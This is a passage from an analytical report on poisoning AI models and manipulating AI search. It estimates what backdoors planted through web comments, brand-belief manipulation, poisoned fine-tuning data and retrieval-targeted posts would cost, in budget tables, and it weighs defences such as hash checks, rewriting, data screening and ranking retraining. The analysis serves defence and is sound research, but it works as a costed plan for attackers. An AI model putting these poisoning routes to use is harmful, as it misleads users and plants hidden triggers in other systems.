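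NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested the effect in March 2025. It put each of 15 false claims that the network had spread to ten chatbots in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it, and 18% gave no information. Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles as sources.

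Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a small audit of four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and reached a different conclusion. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, with most of those describing the claims as unverified or disputed. They think the references result from data voids, where chatbots refer to the network because reliable sites have published little about the question.

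The 33% and 5% rates of repeated falsehoods measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and a third of its prompts asked for help with propaganda. Both choices raise the rate. NewsGuard's figure shows how chatbots respond when asked about those claims, not how often ordinary users encounter them. Alyukov and colleagues' audit was small and took place some months later, when the services may have changed.

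Alyukov and colleagues have the better case on the mechanism. When a chatbot links to one of the network's articles, it most likely found the article through a web search, and retrieval is enough to explain the answer. A model that had learned the claim in training could repeat it without a link. To detect that kind of learning, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the network grew, while accounting for other differences between the models.

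The disagreement about intent is smaller than it looks. A data void explains why the network's pages reach a chatbot's answers, but somebody still had to publish them. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that reliable sites ignore.

DFRLab's 2026 audit found the network's articles in Common Crawl, but it is not known whether enough of them pass developers' filters to change a model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes a less direct route through several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect the network's material for training and AI search may find it. Wikipedia's text is more likely to be trusted than the network's own pages, but its volunteers can remove the material.

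Once an article is online, crawlers can collect it for training and AI search can retrieve it, at no further cost to the network's operators. Because they don't have to choose between the two stages, their spending doesn't show which one they prefer.

### Attacks that leave no record

Observers notice poisoned content mostly when an answer links to it, so the known cases are skewed towards retrieval. If someone manipulated a model's beliefs through training, the model might seem to prefer one stove, for example, with no link to follow or trigger to discover. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. The apparent absence of attacks through expired domains is also weak evidence, because only a small part of the affected images was checked.

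Failures are missing as well. A brand that pays for 300 articles and never appears in an answer has no reason to tell anyone, and its vendor has an incentive not to. Netcraft's 58 malicious links can't be turned into a success rate because the number of phishing pages that criminals hoped to get into AI answers is unknown. More than half may have succeeded if there were 100 such pages, but almost all failed if there were 100,000.

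Legitimate marketing can be mistaken for paid GEO. An AI answer shows a page's address but not who paid for the page, so a reader can't tell a vendor's article from a customer's sincere praise. Liu and colleagues advise against calling any single page paid GEO without outside evidence. They suggest looking for several suspicious signs together, such as near-identical posts on several platforms at once or an account that suddenly changes subject. Ordinary press campaigns can produce some of the same signs.

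Vendors may also prefer retrieval because its results are easier to demonstrate. A GEO vendor can show a customer ten answers within a week or two. A vendor that sold influence through training would have to ask the customer to wait months for the next model, and even then neither could tell whether the articles had caused any change. Customers couldn't tell an honest vendor from a fraud, so few would pay, even if the method worked. A government or large company running its own campaign doesn't have to convince a customer, and can afford to spend money on an effect it may never be able to measure.

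## Cost, reach and duration compared across the stages

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists three well-known results: 250 documents for a backdoor, $60 for part of an image dataset, and a success rate above 90% for poisoned retrieval. An attacker can't use these figures to choose a stage, because one is a number of documents, one is a price and one is a success rate. He needs all three measures for every stage, as well as how long he must wait, how many answers he will change and how long the change will last.

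In the table below, measured figures come from experiments or purchases, and calculated figures combine measurements with assumptions. The last row is a judgement.

| | Pretraining: backdoor | Pretraining: belief manipulation | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry cost** | Price of a comment on an ordinary website (unknown) | Price of a comment on an ordinary website (unknown) | Price of access to a contractor's work or a popular dataset (unknown) | $14 for 13 posts (measured) |
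| **Dose** | 250 documents for gibberish (measured) | About 10,000 comments (calculated) | 50 to 90 examples for one backdoor (measured) | One page in a data void (measured) |
| **Chance of success** | After realistic fine-tuning (unknown) | Shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning (measured) | Over 80% once the examples are in (measured) | 1% to 29% of answers (calculated) |
| **Delay** | Three months or more (calculated) | Three months or more (calculated) | Time until the next round of training (unknown) | One hour to over five days (measured) |
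| **Reach** | Prompts that contain the trigger (unknown) | All answers on the topic (unknown) | All users, or only the attacker's own copy (unknown) | Questions that lead the service to the page (unknown) |
| **Duration** | Until later training weakens it (unknown) | Until later training weakens it (unknown) | Until later training weakens it (unknown) | At least four days after deletion, in one case (measured) |
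| **Evidence** | Good on dose, poor on what follows | Conflicting results from small models | Good on dose, almost none on access | Good for data voids, poor for contested topics |

The number of answers an attack reaches is unknown at every stage. AI search is growing. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that Google's searches are increasing at their fastest rate in five years, and that questions in AI Mode, its conversational search, are about three times as long as ordinary searches. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, reports that AI Mode's usage is growing faster than its revenue. This growth extends an attacker's reach at no extra cost. But growth rates don't show how many people ask about camping stoves, so any budget for an attack has to assume that number.

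### What a placement costs

The budgets for web comments so far use an invented price of five cents each. Prices for fake social media activity suggest that this is a reasonable guess. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 comments, or five euro cents each. In an earlier purchase for a NATO research centre, Bay and Fredheim paid €300 for 3,530 comments and about 51,000 likes, views and followers, so each comment cost at most 8.5 euro cents.

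Comments now seem to be cheaper. For the same centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, paid €121 for 17,442 comments on their own adverts, or 0.7 euro cents each. This average combines very different results across platforms. Instagram showed more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, while almost none appeared on Facebook and none on TikTok.

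The attacker may also need fake accounts. A text-message code to verify one costs 10 to 12 cents on average at X, TikTok and Amazon, according to the University of Cambridge. The average across platforms is $0.26 in the United States but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. In Cambridge's tests on American Facebook accounts, 21% of verification attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a ten-cent code costs about 48 cents per verified account if the seller charges for failures.

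If a platform bans a 48-cent account after it has posted 20 comments, the account adds 2.4 cents to the cost of each comment. Platforms ban many such accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that half of the accounts that had delivered their fake activity were gone after five weeks, but the activity often lasted longer. After four weeks, 43% of it was still visible on X, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. Deletion does more harm to an attacker waiting for a training crawl than to one who only needs AI search to find a post for a week.

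These studies priced comments on social media, and those prices may not apply to ordinary websites. Maya's comment box requires no account, so a comment there could cost less, but a spam filter could make it cost far more. The studies also didn't price old domains with existing links, which were the most successful kind of site in Guerra and colleagues' test of data voids.

Writing the text costs far less than placing it. At the $5 per million tokens paid in the study of medical misinformation, generating 260,000 short comments costs about $65, while placing them at five cents each costs $13,000. Generated text has become cheaper since then, but even free text would reduce the total by only half a percent.

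Because writing costs so little, an attacker can revise the text to make each placement more effective. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on ten poisoned examples each, to make them insert a chosen name, year or place when performing a particular task. The attack succeeded 26.0% of the time on average when each example mentioned the target once, and 57.7% when each mentioned it five times. The extra mentions cost almost nothing.

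### Two budgets for pretraining

To implant the gibberish backdoor, a saboteur must post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into a corpus like Dolma 3. At five cents each, that costs $315. Graf and colleagues make a similar estimate but count the pages where a saboteur would have to try to comment. They put the number between 100,000 and a million, which they think automated commenting could handle.

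This calculation is unreliable because Souly and colleagues measured the dose in documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the inclusion rate is for comments of about 37 words. Matching the total amount of text would mean placing about 212,000 comments to get 8,400 into the corpus. That would cost $10,600, 34 times as much as the calculation gives.

Neither total is reliable. If a model learns a backdoor from the number of separate times the trigger appears in its training data, short comments might work almost as well as long documents. If it needs long stretches of gibberish, even 8,400 comments might fail. Nobody has tested which is true. The comments in the inclusion study were also ordinary questions and answers, whereas a moderator would immediately delete gibberish. A developer that uses a model to rewrite its training pages would remove nearly all the gibberish that moderators missed.

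In the brand experiments, the smallest dose of belief manipulation in the largest model was 0.001% of 52 billion tokens. For the stove seller, that is about 10,000 comments in the corpus, or 260,000 placements. This dose produced a shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning.

A commercial corpus is much larger. To reach the same share of 15 trillion tokens, the seller must get three million comments included, which takes about 76 million placements. Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl has only roughly 73 million pages with comment sections, so he would have to comment on every one of them, including those that require an account, and more than once on some. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens normally draws on several crawls, which would give him more pages, but the campaign would still be conspicuous.

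The table below shows what these campaigns would cost at one cent per comment (slightly more than the price in the recent NATO purchase), at five cents, and at the $1.08 per post that a Chinese GEO vendor charged.

| Goal | Placements | At 1 cent | At 5 cents | At $1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 250 comments included | 6,300 | $63 | $315 | $6,800 |
| Backdoor, same amount of text as 250 documents | 212,000 | $2,100 | $10,600 | $229,000 |
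| Belief manipulation, 52 billion tokens | 260,000 | $2,600 | $13,000 | $281,000 |
| Belief manipulation, same share of 15 trillion tokens | 76 million | $760,000 | $3.8 million | $82 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 290, and it is unsettled which one applies to a commercial model. If the number of poisoned examples determines the effect, 260,000 placements are enough for a corpus of any size. The brand experiments suggest that it does, but the experiments by Churina and colleagues and by Draganov and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the poisoned share of the training data. No experiment has varied number and share separately for belief manipulation in pretraining.

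### A budget for retrieval

For retrieval, it is possible to estimate the cost of each changed answer:

$$\text{cost per changed answer} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{questions per day} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{days}}$$

Suppose the stove seller buys the same $14 package of 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought, and the posts stay in the index for 30 days. Campers ask 5,000 relevant questions in that time, and the posts change 1% of the answers, the same success rate as for the invented keyboard. The seller then pays 28 cents for each of the 50 changed answers. Each is worth ten cents to him, so he loses money. He would break even at a success rate of 2.8%.

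The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Cost per changed answer |
|---|---|
| None | 28 cents |
| Success rate of 7.5%, the average in the first live experiment | 3.7 cents |
| Success rate of 28.8%, the average in the replication | 1.0 cent |
| Posts last 7 days | $1.20 |
| Posts last 300 days | 2.8 cents |
| A tenth as many questions | $2.80 |
| Ten times as many questions | 2.8 cents |

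Changing two assumptions at once widens the range. With ten times as many questions and a success rate of 28.8%, a changed answer costs a tenth of a cent. With a tenth as many questions and posts that last a week, it costs $12. The lower cost is unlikely, because the replication used topics nobody else had written about, and few people ask about such topics.

The same formula can estimate the cost of belief manipulation through pretraining. If the seller spends $13,000 on comments, the model stays in use for a year, and the 2.3-point shift means that 2.3% of answers change, each changed answer costs about $9. This conversion is rough, because the experiment measured which of two answers was more probable under the model, not what the model would write. If the seller needs 76 million placements, each changed answer costs about $2,700.

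Pretraining looks better for subjects that more people ask about. At ten cents per answer, the $13,000 campaign breaks even at about 15,000 questions a day, a number that a car or phone maker might attract. But retrieval also gets cheaper with more questions, so it keeps its advantage as long as the service searches the web. Influence through training makes most sense when the model answers without searching, or when the attacker wants an effect that no citation can reveal.

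### The cheapest stage for each attacker

Retrieval is the obvious choice for the stove seller. His posts can work within days, and he can stop paying if they don't. He would profit from a GEO vendor's cheaper contracts if the vendor really got Tarnwick into 80% of the answers.

Fine-tuning would be better still if he could cheaply get a few examples into a developer's data. At *PoisonForge*'s average success rate of 57.7%, he would change about 35,000 answers in a year, worth $3,500. That is the most he should spend, including the risk of being caught. Even that may be too much, since a commercial fine-tuning set is large and ten examples might have no effect on it.

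A fraudster needs fewer answers, but each must be worth more. Suppose forty people ask an AI service for the phone number of a small firm that has never published one. If the fraudster's $14 package gets a fake number into 29% of the answers, he reaches about 12 people at $1.20 each. If each answer is worth $5 to him, he makes a profit, provided he doesn't spend too much looking for firms where the trick works.

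He could earn far more from a backdoor that makes an agent run his commands, but it would also cost much more. The dose that worked reliably in Hu and colleagues' largest model was about 500,000 documents. Even if one comment counted as a document, he would need 12.6 million placements, which would cost $630,000 at five cents each. With a rare trigger, he must also pay to place the trigger somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary trigger, such as a folder name that the victim already uses, avoids this second expense.

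A government can use both routes at once, and if its own media have already published the text for domestic readers, influencing a model costs nothing extra. Waight and colleagues further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on media coordinated by the Chinese state. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 480 times as many matching documents. But the 6,400 documents came after the model's original training, which probably made them more influential than the same number scattered through a corpus.

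Governments that publish in smaller languages have less text to compete with. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could saturate such languages more easily. Retrieval can add to the effect. Li and colleagues found that a system's answers in different languages diverge further when it retrieves state media aimed at foreigners.

Pretraining suits the saboteur best. He doesn't need customers, so a delay of several months doesn't matter to him, and he can publish on his own website instead of paying for comments. There he can write whole documents of 1,680 tokens, which removes the mismatch in the backdoor budget. The text for 250 of them costs about $2. Getting them collected is harder, since Common Crawl had stored poison from only three of the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues followed.

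Making a model worse at everything costs a saboteur much more, because the amount of poisoned data required grows with the size of the corpus in Halder and colleagues' power law.

### Where the evidence conflicts

The different kinds of evidence all indicate that writing costs little, that a few posts can fill a data void, and that retrieval works faster than training. They conflict on how well retrieval works for subjects with competition. Chinese vendors promise to appear in eight answers out of ten, while details of the Fudan researchers' invented keyboard appeared in about 1%. The vendors use established accounts and write their own tests, which may explain part of the gap. Whether the seller makes a profit depends on the true rate, which only an independent test of a vendor's work on an ordinary product could establish.

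Two pretraining experiments gave conflicting results on which form of poison works better. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating a rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations. With the ordinary trigger, their success rates after fine-tuning were 92.7% and 3.2%. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, claims in plain prose lost their entire effect after fine-tuning, while claims in conversations kept a little. The prose in the first experiment covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles, and the second used 40 short questions and answers per brand, so variety may matter more than form. If so, the budget for belief manipulation may be too high, because a seller could easily have a model write more varied comments.

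The evidence on large models also conflicts. The brand experiments suggest that fine-tuning removes most of a bias, and more of it in larger models. Yet Waight and colleagues found signs of state influence in fine-tuned commercial models. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. The gap was wider in larger models. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

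State media make up a much larger share of the Chinese data than the brand poison did of its corpus, and they have been accumulating for years, so the bias they introduce might survive fine-tuning where a smaller one does not. But the comparison between languages can't separate the effect of state media from everything else that differs between Chinese and English text, including developers' fine-tuning examples. It supports the idea that a government can influence commercial models through training, but it doesn't show how many documents a new campaign would need.

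## What defences cost and how much protection they buy

A defence that adds $1,000 to the cost of an attack deters only attackers who expected a profit of less than $1,000. Its value therefore depends on how much the attackers stand to gain, as well as on how much poisoned data it catches.

### Protection per dollar

The protection per dollar of a defence is

$$\frac{E_0 - E_1}{m + d + k}$$

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the expected loss without the defence and *E*<sub>1</sub> the expected loss with it. The cost has three parts: the money *m* spent on building and running the defence, the value *d* of the good data it discards, and the value *k* of any model quality it destroys.

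Suppose poisoning causes an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and a filter reduces this to $40,000. The filter costs $20,000 to run, discards data worth $15,000 and reduces the model's value by $5,000. It therefore prevents $60,000 of harm at a total cost of $40,000, or $1.50 of harm for each dollar. A defence is worth having if it prevents more than $1 of harm per dollar, but the developer may still refuse to pay for it if users bear most of the loss.

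The expected loss from each possible attacker is the chance that they attack, times the chance that they succeed, times the harm a successful attack does. Filters are usually advertised as lowering the chance of success, but a determined attacker can undo that effect by trying more often.

### Why partial filters disappoint

Catching 90% of placements sounds like 90% protection. But an attacker who wants *n* documents in a corpus makes *n*/*p* attempts, where *p* is the inclusion probability, and if a filter removes nine placements in ten he can make ten times as many. At a cost of *c* per attempt, a filter that removes a share *f* of placements raises his bill from *cn*/*p* to

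$$\frac{cn}{p(1-f)}$$

Whether this stops him depends on the price of one more attempt. A belief-manipulation campaign of 260,000 comments would cost:

| Price of a comment | No filter | Filter that removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $260 | $2,600 |
| 1 cent | $2,600 | $26,000 |
| 5 cents | $13,000 | $130,000 |

A car maker that expects to gain $50,000 gives up only if comments cost five cents each. A government with a budget of $1 million pays at all three prices. The filter therefore helps a lot in only one of the six cases, against the car maker at five cents a comment, and does almost nothing in the other five.

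Doubling *c* raises the campaign's cost as much as halving *p*, so a measure that makes each comment more expensive, such as a bot check, can protect as well as a better filter. The effects multiply when the two are combined, so a filter that removes 90% of placements and a check that doubles the price of a comment together make the campaign 20 times as expensive.

Partial filters work better where attackers can't easily try again. A contractor who slips bad examples into his work may lose his job after the first few rejections. Very large campaigns can also run out of places to post. Reaching the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus takes about 76 million comments. A filter that removes 90% of them would raise that to 760 million, ten times the number of pages with comment sections in a monthly Common Crawl release.

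Other defences close a route completely, so that extra attempts don't help. The way websites load adverts closes the advertising route by accident. But an attacker who finds one route closed takes the next cheapest. If the routes cost *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, he pays

$$\min(C_1, C_2, \dots)$$

so closing the cheapest one adds only the difference between its price and that of the runner-up. Stripping comments from training data would do little against a saboteur with his own website. It would do even less against the stove seller, who already prefers retrieval.

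### Hashes and snapshots

The clearest example of a defence that closes a route of attack is the use of hashes to protect image datasets from people who buy expired domains. When the makers of a dataset first collect an image, they compute its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and publish it with the link. A downloader computes the hash again and discards any image that doesn't match. Anyone who makes this check will not train on images that a domain's new owner has substituted.

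Carlini and colleagues recommended that the makers of all ten datasets they had studied publish hashes, and six now do, including LAION-400M but not COYO-700M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the program that had made 75% of the download requests they observed. A published hash protects only people who check their downloads against it. Two older face datasets had always come with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

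Hashing an image takes very little computation, but checking hashes discards usable data because websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and each harmless change breaks the match. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A strict hash check would have discarded 62% of the available images to exclude the fraction of a percent that an attacker could cheaply control.

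A looser hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can design images that get past it. A developer could instead discard mismatched images only if the domain has also changed hands, the test Carlini and colleagues used to search for past attacks. This would keep most of the data but miss an attacker who breaks into a site instead of buying its domain.

Carlini and colleagues also propose two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots to make frontrunning harder. If the snapshot program copied articles in random order over a period *T*, and volunteers took a time Δ to undo a bad edit, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random moment would be

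$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to undo and the snapshot takes 24 hours, the first proposal would keep out about 90% of the vandalism. The second proposal is to hold the finished snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of all reverted edits are undone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism that gets through by a factor of five.

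Both changes would catch only some malicious edits, but an attacker couldn't easily compensate by making more. If a day's delay cut the 6.5% success rate of well-timed edits by the same factor of five, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 19,000 edits instead of 3,800, and Wikipedia bans people for far fewer. The delay would make the data a day older and require some programming, but volunteers already do the corrections. These figures come from records of past edits, and nobody has tried either change. Both would work less well where few volunteers are watching, as on obscure articles and in small languages, and neither would help against a false claim that looks true to every editor who reads it.

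The rest of the web has no trusted original and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could look for consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The same rule could backfire for text, because many sites also repeat propaganda. It would easily admit the 3.1 million Chinese documents that share long passages with state-scripted articles, but exclude a careful article published on only one site.

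### Comments and rewriting

Graf and colleagues propose text extraction that recognises comment sections and either drops them or filters them separately. Dropping them would prevent nearly all influence through comments wherever the software recognised them. Only 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, so the loss of data would be limited. The rule would be much harder to apply to forums, where users write everything.

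A milder option is to give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account, which make up only about 0.8% of the crawl. The seller would then have to use pages that require accounts, which would raise the price of a comment by about half, from 5 cents to 7.4 cents.

Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Most new comments are honest, so the signal is weak for any single page. It would be stronger if the same claim about a stove appeared on thousands of old pages in the same month. But crawlers don't revisit every page, and a page new to the crawler has no earlier copy to compare. Graf and colleagues tested neither this comparison nor the new kind of extraction.

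They did test rewriting. They placed four kinds of poison in documents that had passed all the filters, split the documents into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had a small OpenAI model rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below shows the factor by which rewriting multiplies the number of placements an attacker would need.

| Poison | Documents in which it survived | Placements needed |
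|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the user's own prompt | 1.0% | 100 times |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 83 times |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% | 15 times |
| Claims that one brand is better | 65.3% | 1.5 times |

Rewriting documents raises the cost of the cheapest gibberish backdoor from $315 to about $26,000. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but without the trigger they no longer formed a backdoor. Rewriting raises the cost of the belief-manipulation campaign only from $13,000 to about $20,000, because that attack works through the meaning of the text, which a good paraphrase preserves.

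At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, rewriting a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million. That is a lot to pay for protection against gibberish alone, but developers adopted rewriting to improve the quality of web text, and those who already use it for that purpose get the protection at no extra cost.

### Screening fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to have another model judge every example. Draganov and colleagues tested such a judge model and a simple check for unusual word frequencies, and each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. On clean data, the judge wrongly removed 7.8% of examples and the frequency check 3.6%.

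For a dataset of 52,000 examples, the size used in the study, the judge would throw away about 4,100 good ones. If each cost 50 cents to write, the loss would be about $2,000, which is a modest price for stopping careless attackers.

Neither filter worked against the paper's own attack, which hides a preference in answers that look ordinary. The filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data, even when the judge had an exact description of the attack and the target it favoured. The attack survived 11 defences of this kind. Paraphrasing every answer reduced the average share of answers that named the target from 58% to 36% across two OpenAI models and four targets, though the share rose for one target in one model.

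An outsider would find this attack hard to use. Its effect depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned, and in the main experiments every example was poisoned. Someone who contributes a few dozen examples to a large dataset would probably achieve nothing. The greater danger is a supplier who provides a whole dataset, and a developer can reduce that risk by checking who made the data. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such checks with audits of the trained model.

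Audits also raise false alarms, and a developer who investigated every alarm would spend a lot of time on clean models. When the researchers simply asked poisoned models about their favourite things, a judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same audits did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor after training

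Ordinary fine-tuning is the cheapest repair because developers do it anyway, but they can't rely on it. It removed most of the brand bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models and none of the agent backdoor.

Researchers have designed many methods specifically to remove backdoors. Most were made for image classifiers, and papers report their cost as the accuracy a poisoned model loses during the repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. A repair might harm any model, poisoned or not. To find out, they train a twin of each poisoned model in the same way, but with so little poison (at most ten images) that no backdoor forms. They then apply the same repair to both. If *Q* is accuracy and *D* is the repair, the "tare" is what the twin loses:

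$$\text{tare} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(D(\text{twin}))$$

The name comes from weighing goods in a container, whose own weight has to be subtracted.

In repeated tests of eight defences against one well-known backdoor, seven lowered a clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed the clean model. Plain fine-tuning had a reported accuracy loss of 2.10 points but lowered the clean model's accuracy by only 0.13, so nearly all of the loss arose because the model was poisoned. Xu and colleagues warn against attributing that part of the loss to removing the backdoor, since the poisoned models also started from a lower accuracy than their clean counterparts.

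In some published results, removal seems to improve the model because the victim was undertrained. The benchmark that most of these papers use trained the victims of three attacks with a setting that kept them from reaching full accuracy, so any repair that included more training made up some of the shortfall. When Xu and colleagues changed the setting for one of these attacks, an average gain of 1.84 points in the clean twin became a loss of 0.78. When they made the opposite change for an attack whose victims had been trained properly, a loss of 0.50 became a gain of 2.08. Of the 48 papers on defences that they read, two had relied on such results to claim that removal does not reduce accuracy.

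The tare matters for protection per dollar because a developer rarely knows whether a model is poisoned. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a developer who repairs all of them incurs the tare on 99 clean models for no benefit. The developer can save money by repairing a model only when a detector raises an alarm. With one such method, a clean model loses 3.40 points if it is repaired by mistake. If the detector raised false alarms on 5% of clean models (an invented rate), the average loss per clean model would be 0.17 points, about the same as from fine-tuning every model.

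The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the developer has for the repair. One method lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. These figures shouldn't be used to estimate the loss for a language model, because the experiments used small image classifiers and a point of accuracy on small pictures has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot.

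### Choosing what AI search reads

An AI search service can defend against manipulation between finding pages and writing the answer. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested one such defence, GEO Defender, against GEO methods that change a page's presentation but not its facts. For each question, they took ten ordinary web pages and rewrote one with one of seven GEO methods. A ranking program then passed the top five to a language model. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

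GEO Defender has two parts. The first retrains the ranking program on examples in which an honest page should beat a rewritten one. For a page *d*, the change it makes is

$$r(d) = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d)}$$

where *π* is the ranking program's probability of choosing that page. Training raises *r* for honest pages relative to rewritten ones. It also penalises any difference in *r* between two honest pages, so that their order stays the same. The second part is a list of written advice on judging sources, which the service adds to the model's prompt. The researchers built both parts from 36 examples and tested them on 616 others with five language models:

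| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The last column compares how often the models used honest pages with how often they did so for the same questions when nobody had rewritten anything. A general warning did little except make the models less likely to use any source. In GPT-5.5, it reduced the use of honest pages from 89.7% to 71.7%, and the attack still succeeded 36% of the time.

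Tests of the separate parts on GPT-5.5 show that money is better spent on the new ranking program than on the written advice. The ranking program alone reduced the attack success rate from 45.5% to 10.1% and increased the use of honest pages to 98.8%. Adding the written advice lowered the success rate to 5.0%, but it also reduced the use of honest pages to 86.7%. The advice also makes every prompt longer. If it added a thousand tokens per prompt at ten cents per million tokens, both invented figures, a billion questions would cost an extra $100,000.

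In this test, the defence still worked against the four of seven GEO methods that were new to it, but nobody designed a method to beat it. Each attacker also had only one page, whereas a Chinese vendor sold 13 posts for $14.

The success rate doesn't reflect the good sources a service may lose when it stops using the rewritten pages, which were as accurate as the originals. Many honest site owners follow GEO advice and add statistics and citations. If Maya does this to her stove review, the new ranking program may demote it along with the seller's page. Li and colleagues measured whether other honest pages kept their place, but that doesn't show whether hers would.

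A service could also require corroboration, repeating a claim only if several independent pages support it. This works well against a false claim on one page, but at $1.08 per post, meeting a three-source requirement would cost a seller only about $2 more, and the $14 package already covers five platforms. The rule needs a way to test independence, such as checking whether the posts appeared on the same day in nearly the same words.

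A service could also warn users when an answer has little evidence behind it. This suits data voids, where the only sources may be a few posts by one person. In the test with 56 invented claims, services expressed doubt about a planted page only about a quarter of the time. But many true facts also have only one source, such as a small firm's phone number, which may appear only on its own website. If one in a hundred single-source answers is false, 99 in a hundred warnings are needless, and people will learn to ignore them. Warnings would be more useful if services kept them for questions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about phone numbers and medical advice.

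A service could go further for bank logins and link only to addresses on a verified list. This would block the attack for a narrow but lucrative set of questions, but someone would have to maintain the list.

### Looking for a bottleneck

Defenders could attack the business behind poisoning instead of detecting the poison, and email spam offers a precedent. Savage (2013) describes Click Trajectories, a 2011 project that looked for the link in the spam trade that would be hardest to replace and whose loss would hurt sellers most. The researchers bought medicines, fake luxury goods and software from sites advertised in spam and traced every business involved in each sale.

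Closing websites would have achieved little, because a new domain cost under a dollar and a seller could set one up immediately. Payment processing was harder to replace, because three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods and opening an account at a new bank took days or weeks. Profit was only 16.3% of revenue in the figures Savage presents, so even a short interruption could be serious.

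Trade groups and card companies later acted on this idea. The anti-counterfeiting coalition IACC reports on its *RogueBlock* page that its programme has closed over 5,000 merchant accounts and affected over 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, far more than complaining about sites one at a time could achieve.

The results weren't permanent. A bottleneck is useful only if whoever controls it has a reason to close it. WUSF (2016) reports on an investigator who traced 97% of counterfeit sellers to three large Chinese banks. When brands complained, the banks closed the accounts, but the sellers often reappeared with the same web address and a new account at the same bank. Visa fined banks between $5,000 and $200,000 but was reluctant to push them too hard because they also brought it a huge amount of legitimate business.

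GEO vendors look like a poor target for defenders. They are easy to replace, because there are many of them and some of the software is sold openly. Blocking payments to them would be no easier, since much of GEO is legal and banks have no grounds for refusing payments for legal work. Nobody has published reliable market shares, and the best-known claim to a dominant share, Baifu's 49%, was false.

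Sellers of fake accounts are also replaceable, although strict rules on phone numbers, such as Japan's, can raise their prices. A Japanese verification code costs $4.93, or about 25 cents per comment when spread over 20 comments, which would raise the cost of a five-cent comment to about 30 cents. But an attacker can use a number from any country a platform accepts, so a strict rule in one country mostly leads attackers to use numbers from another.

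Platforms are a more promising target for defences, because AI search services take many of their citations from a few platforms, and sellers can't easily replace those with their own websites. Ordinary websites are similarly concentrated, with WordPress running most of the pages that have comments. Graf and colleagues point out that one change to such software, like limiting how fast a visitor can post, could protect many sites at once.

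Platforms pay for moderation and lose some honest posts to it, but AI search services and their users get much of the benefit.

AI search services are probably in the strongest position, which resembles Visa's. Visa could fine a counterfeiter's bank even though it could not stop him directly. A search service can't moderate Reddit or Sohu, but it can cite a platform less if new accounts there can publish without review, which would give the platform a reason to spend money on moderation. The service would then face Visa's dilemma, because these platforms supply much of the material that makes its answers good. No service has published a test of such a policy, so the comparison with Visa is only a reason to try it.

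### Labels and audits

Another approach is to make commercial influence visible. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that advertising law already requires sellers to label adverts, but that GEO turns promotion into apparently neutral evidence. They make several proposals:

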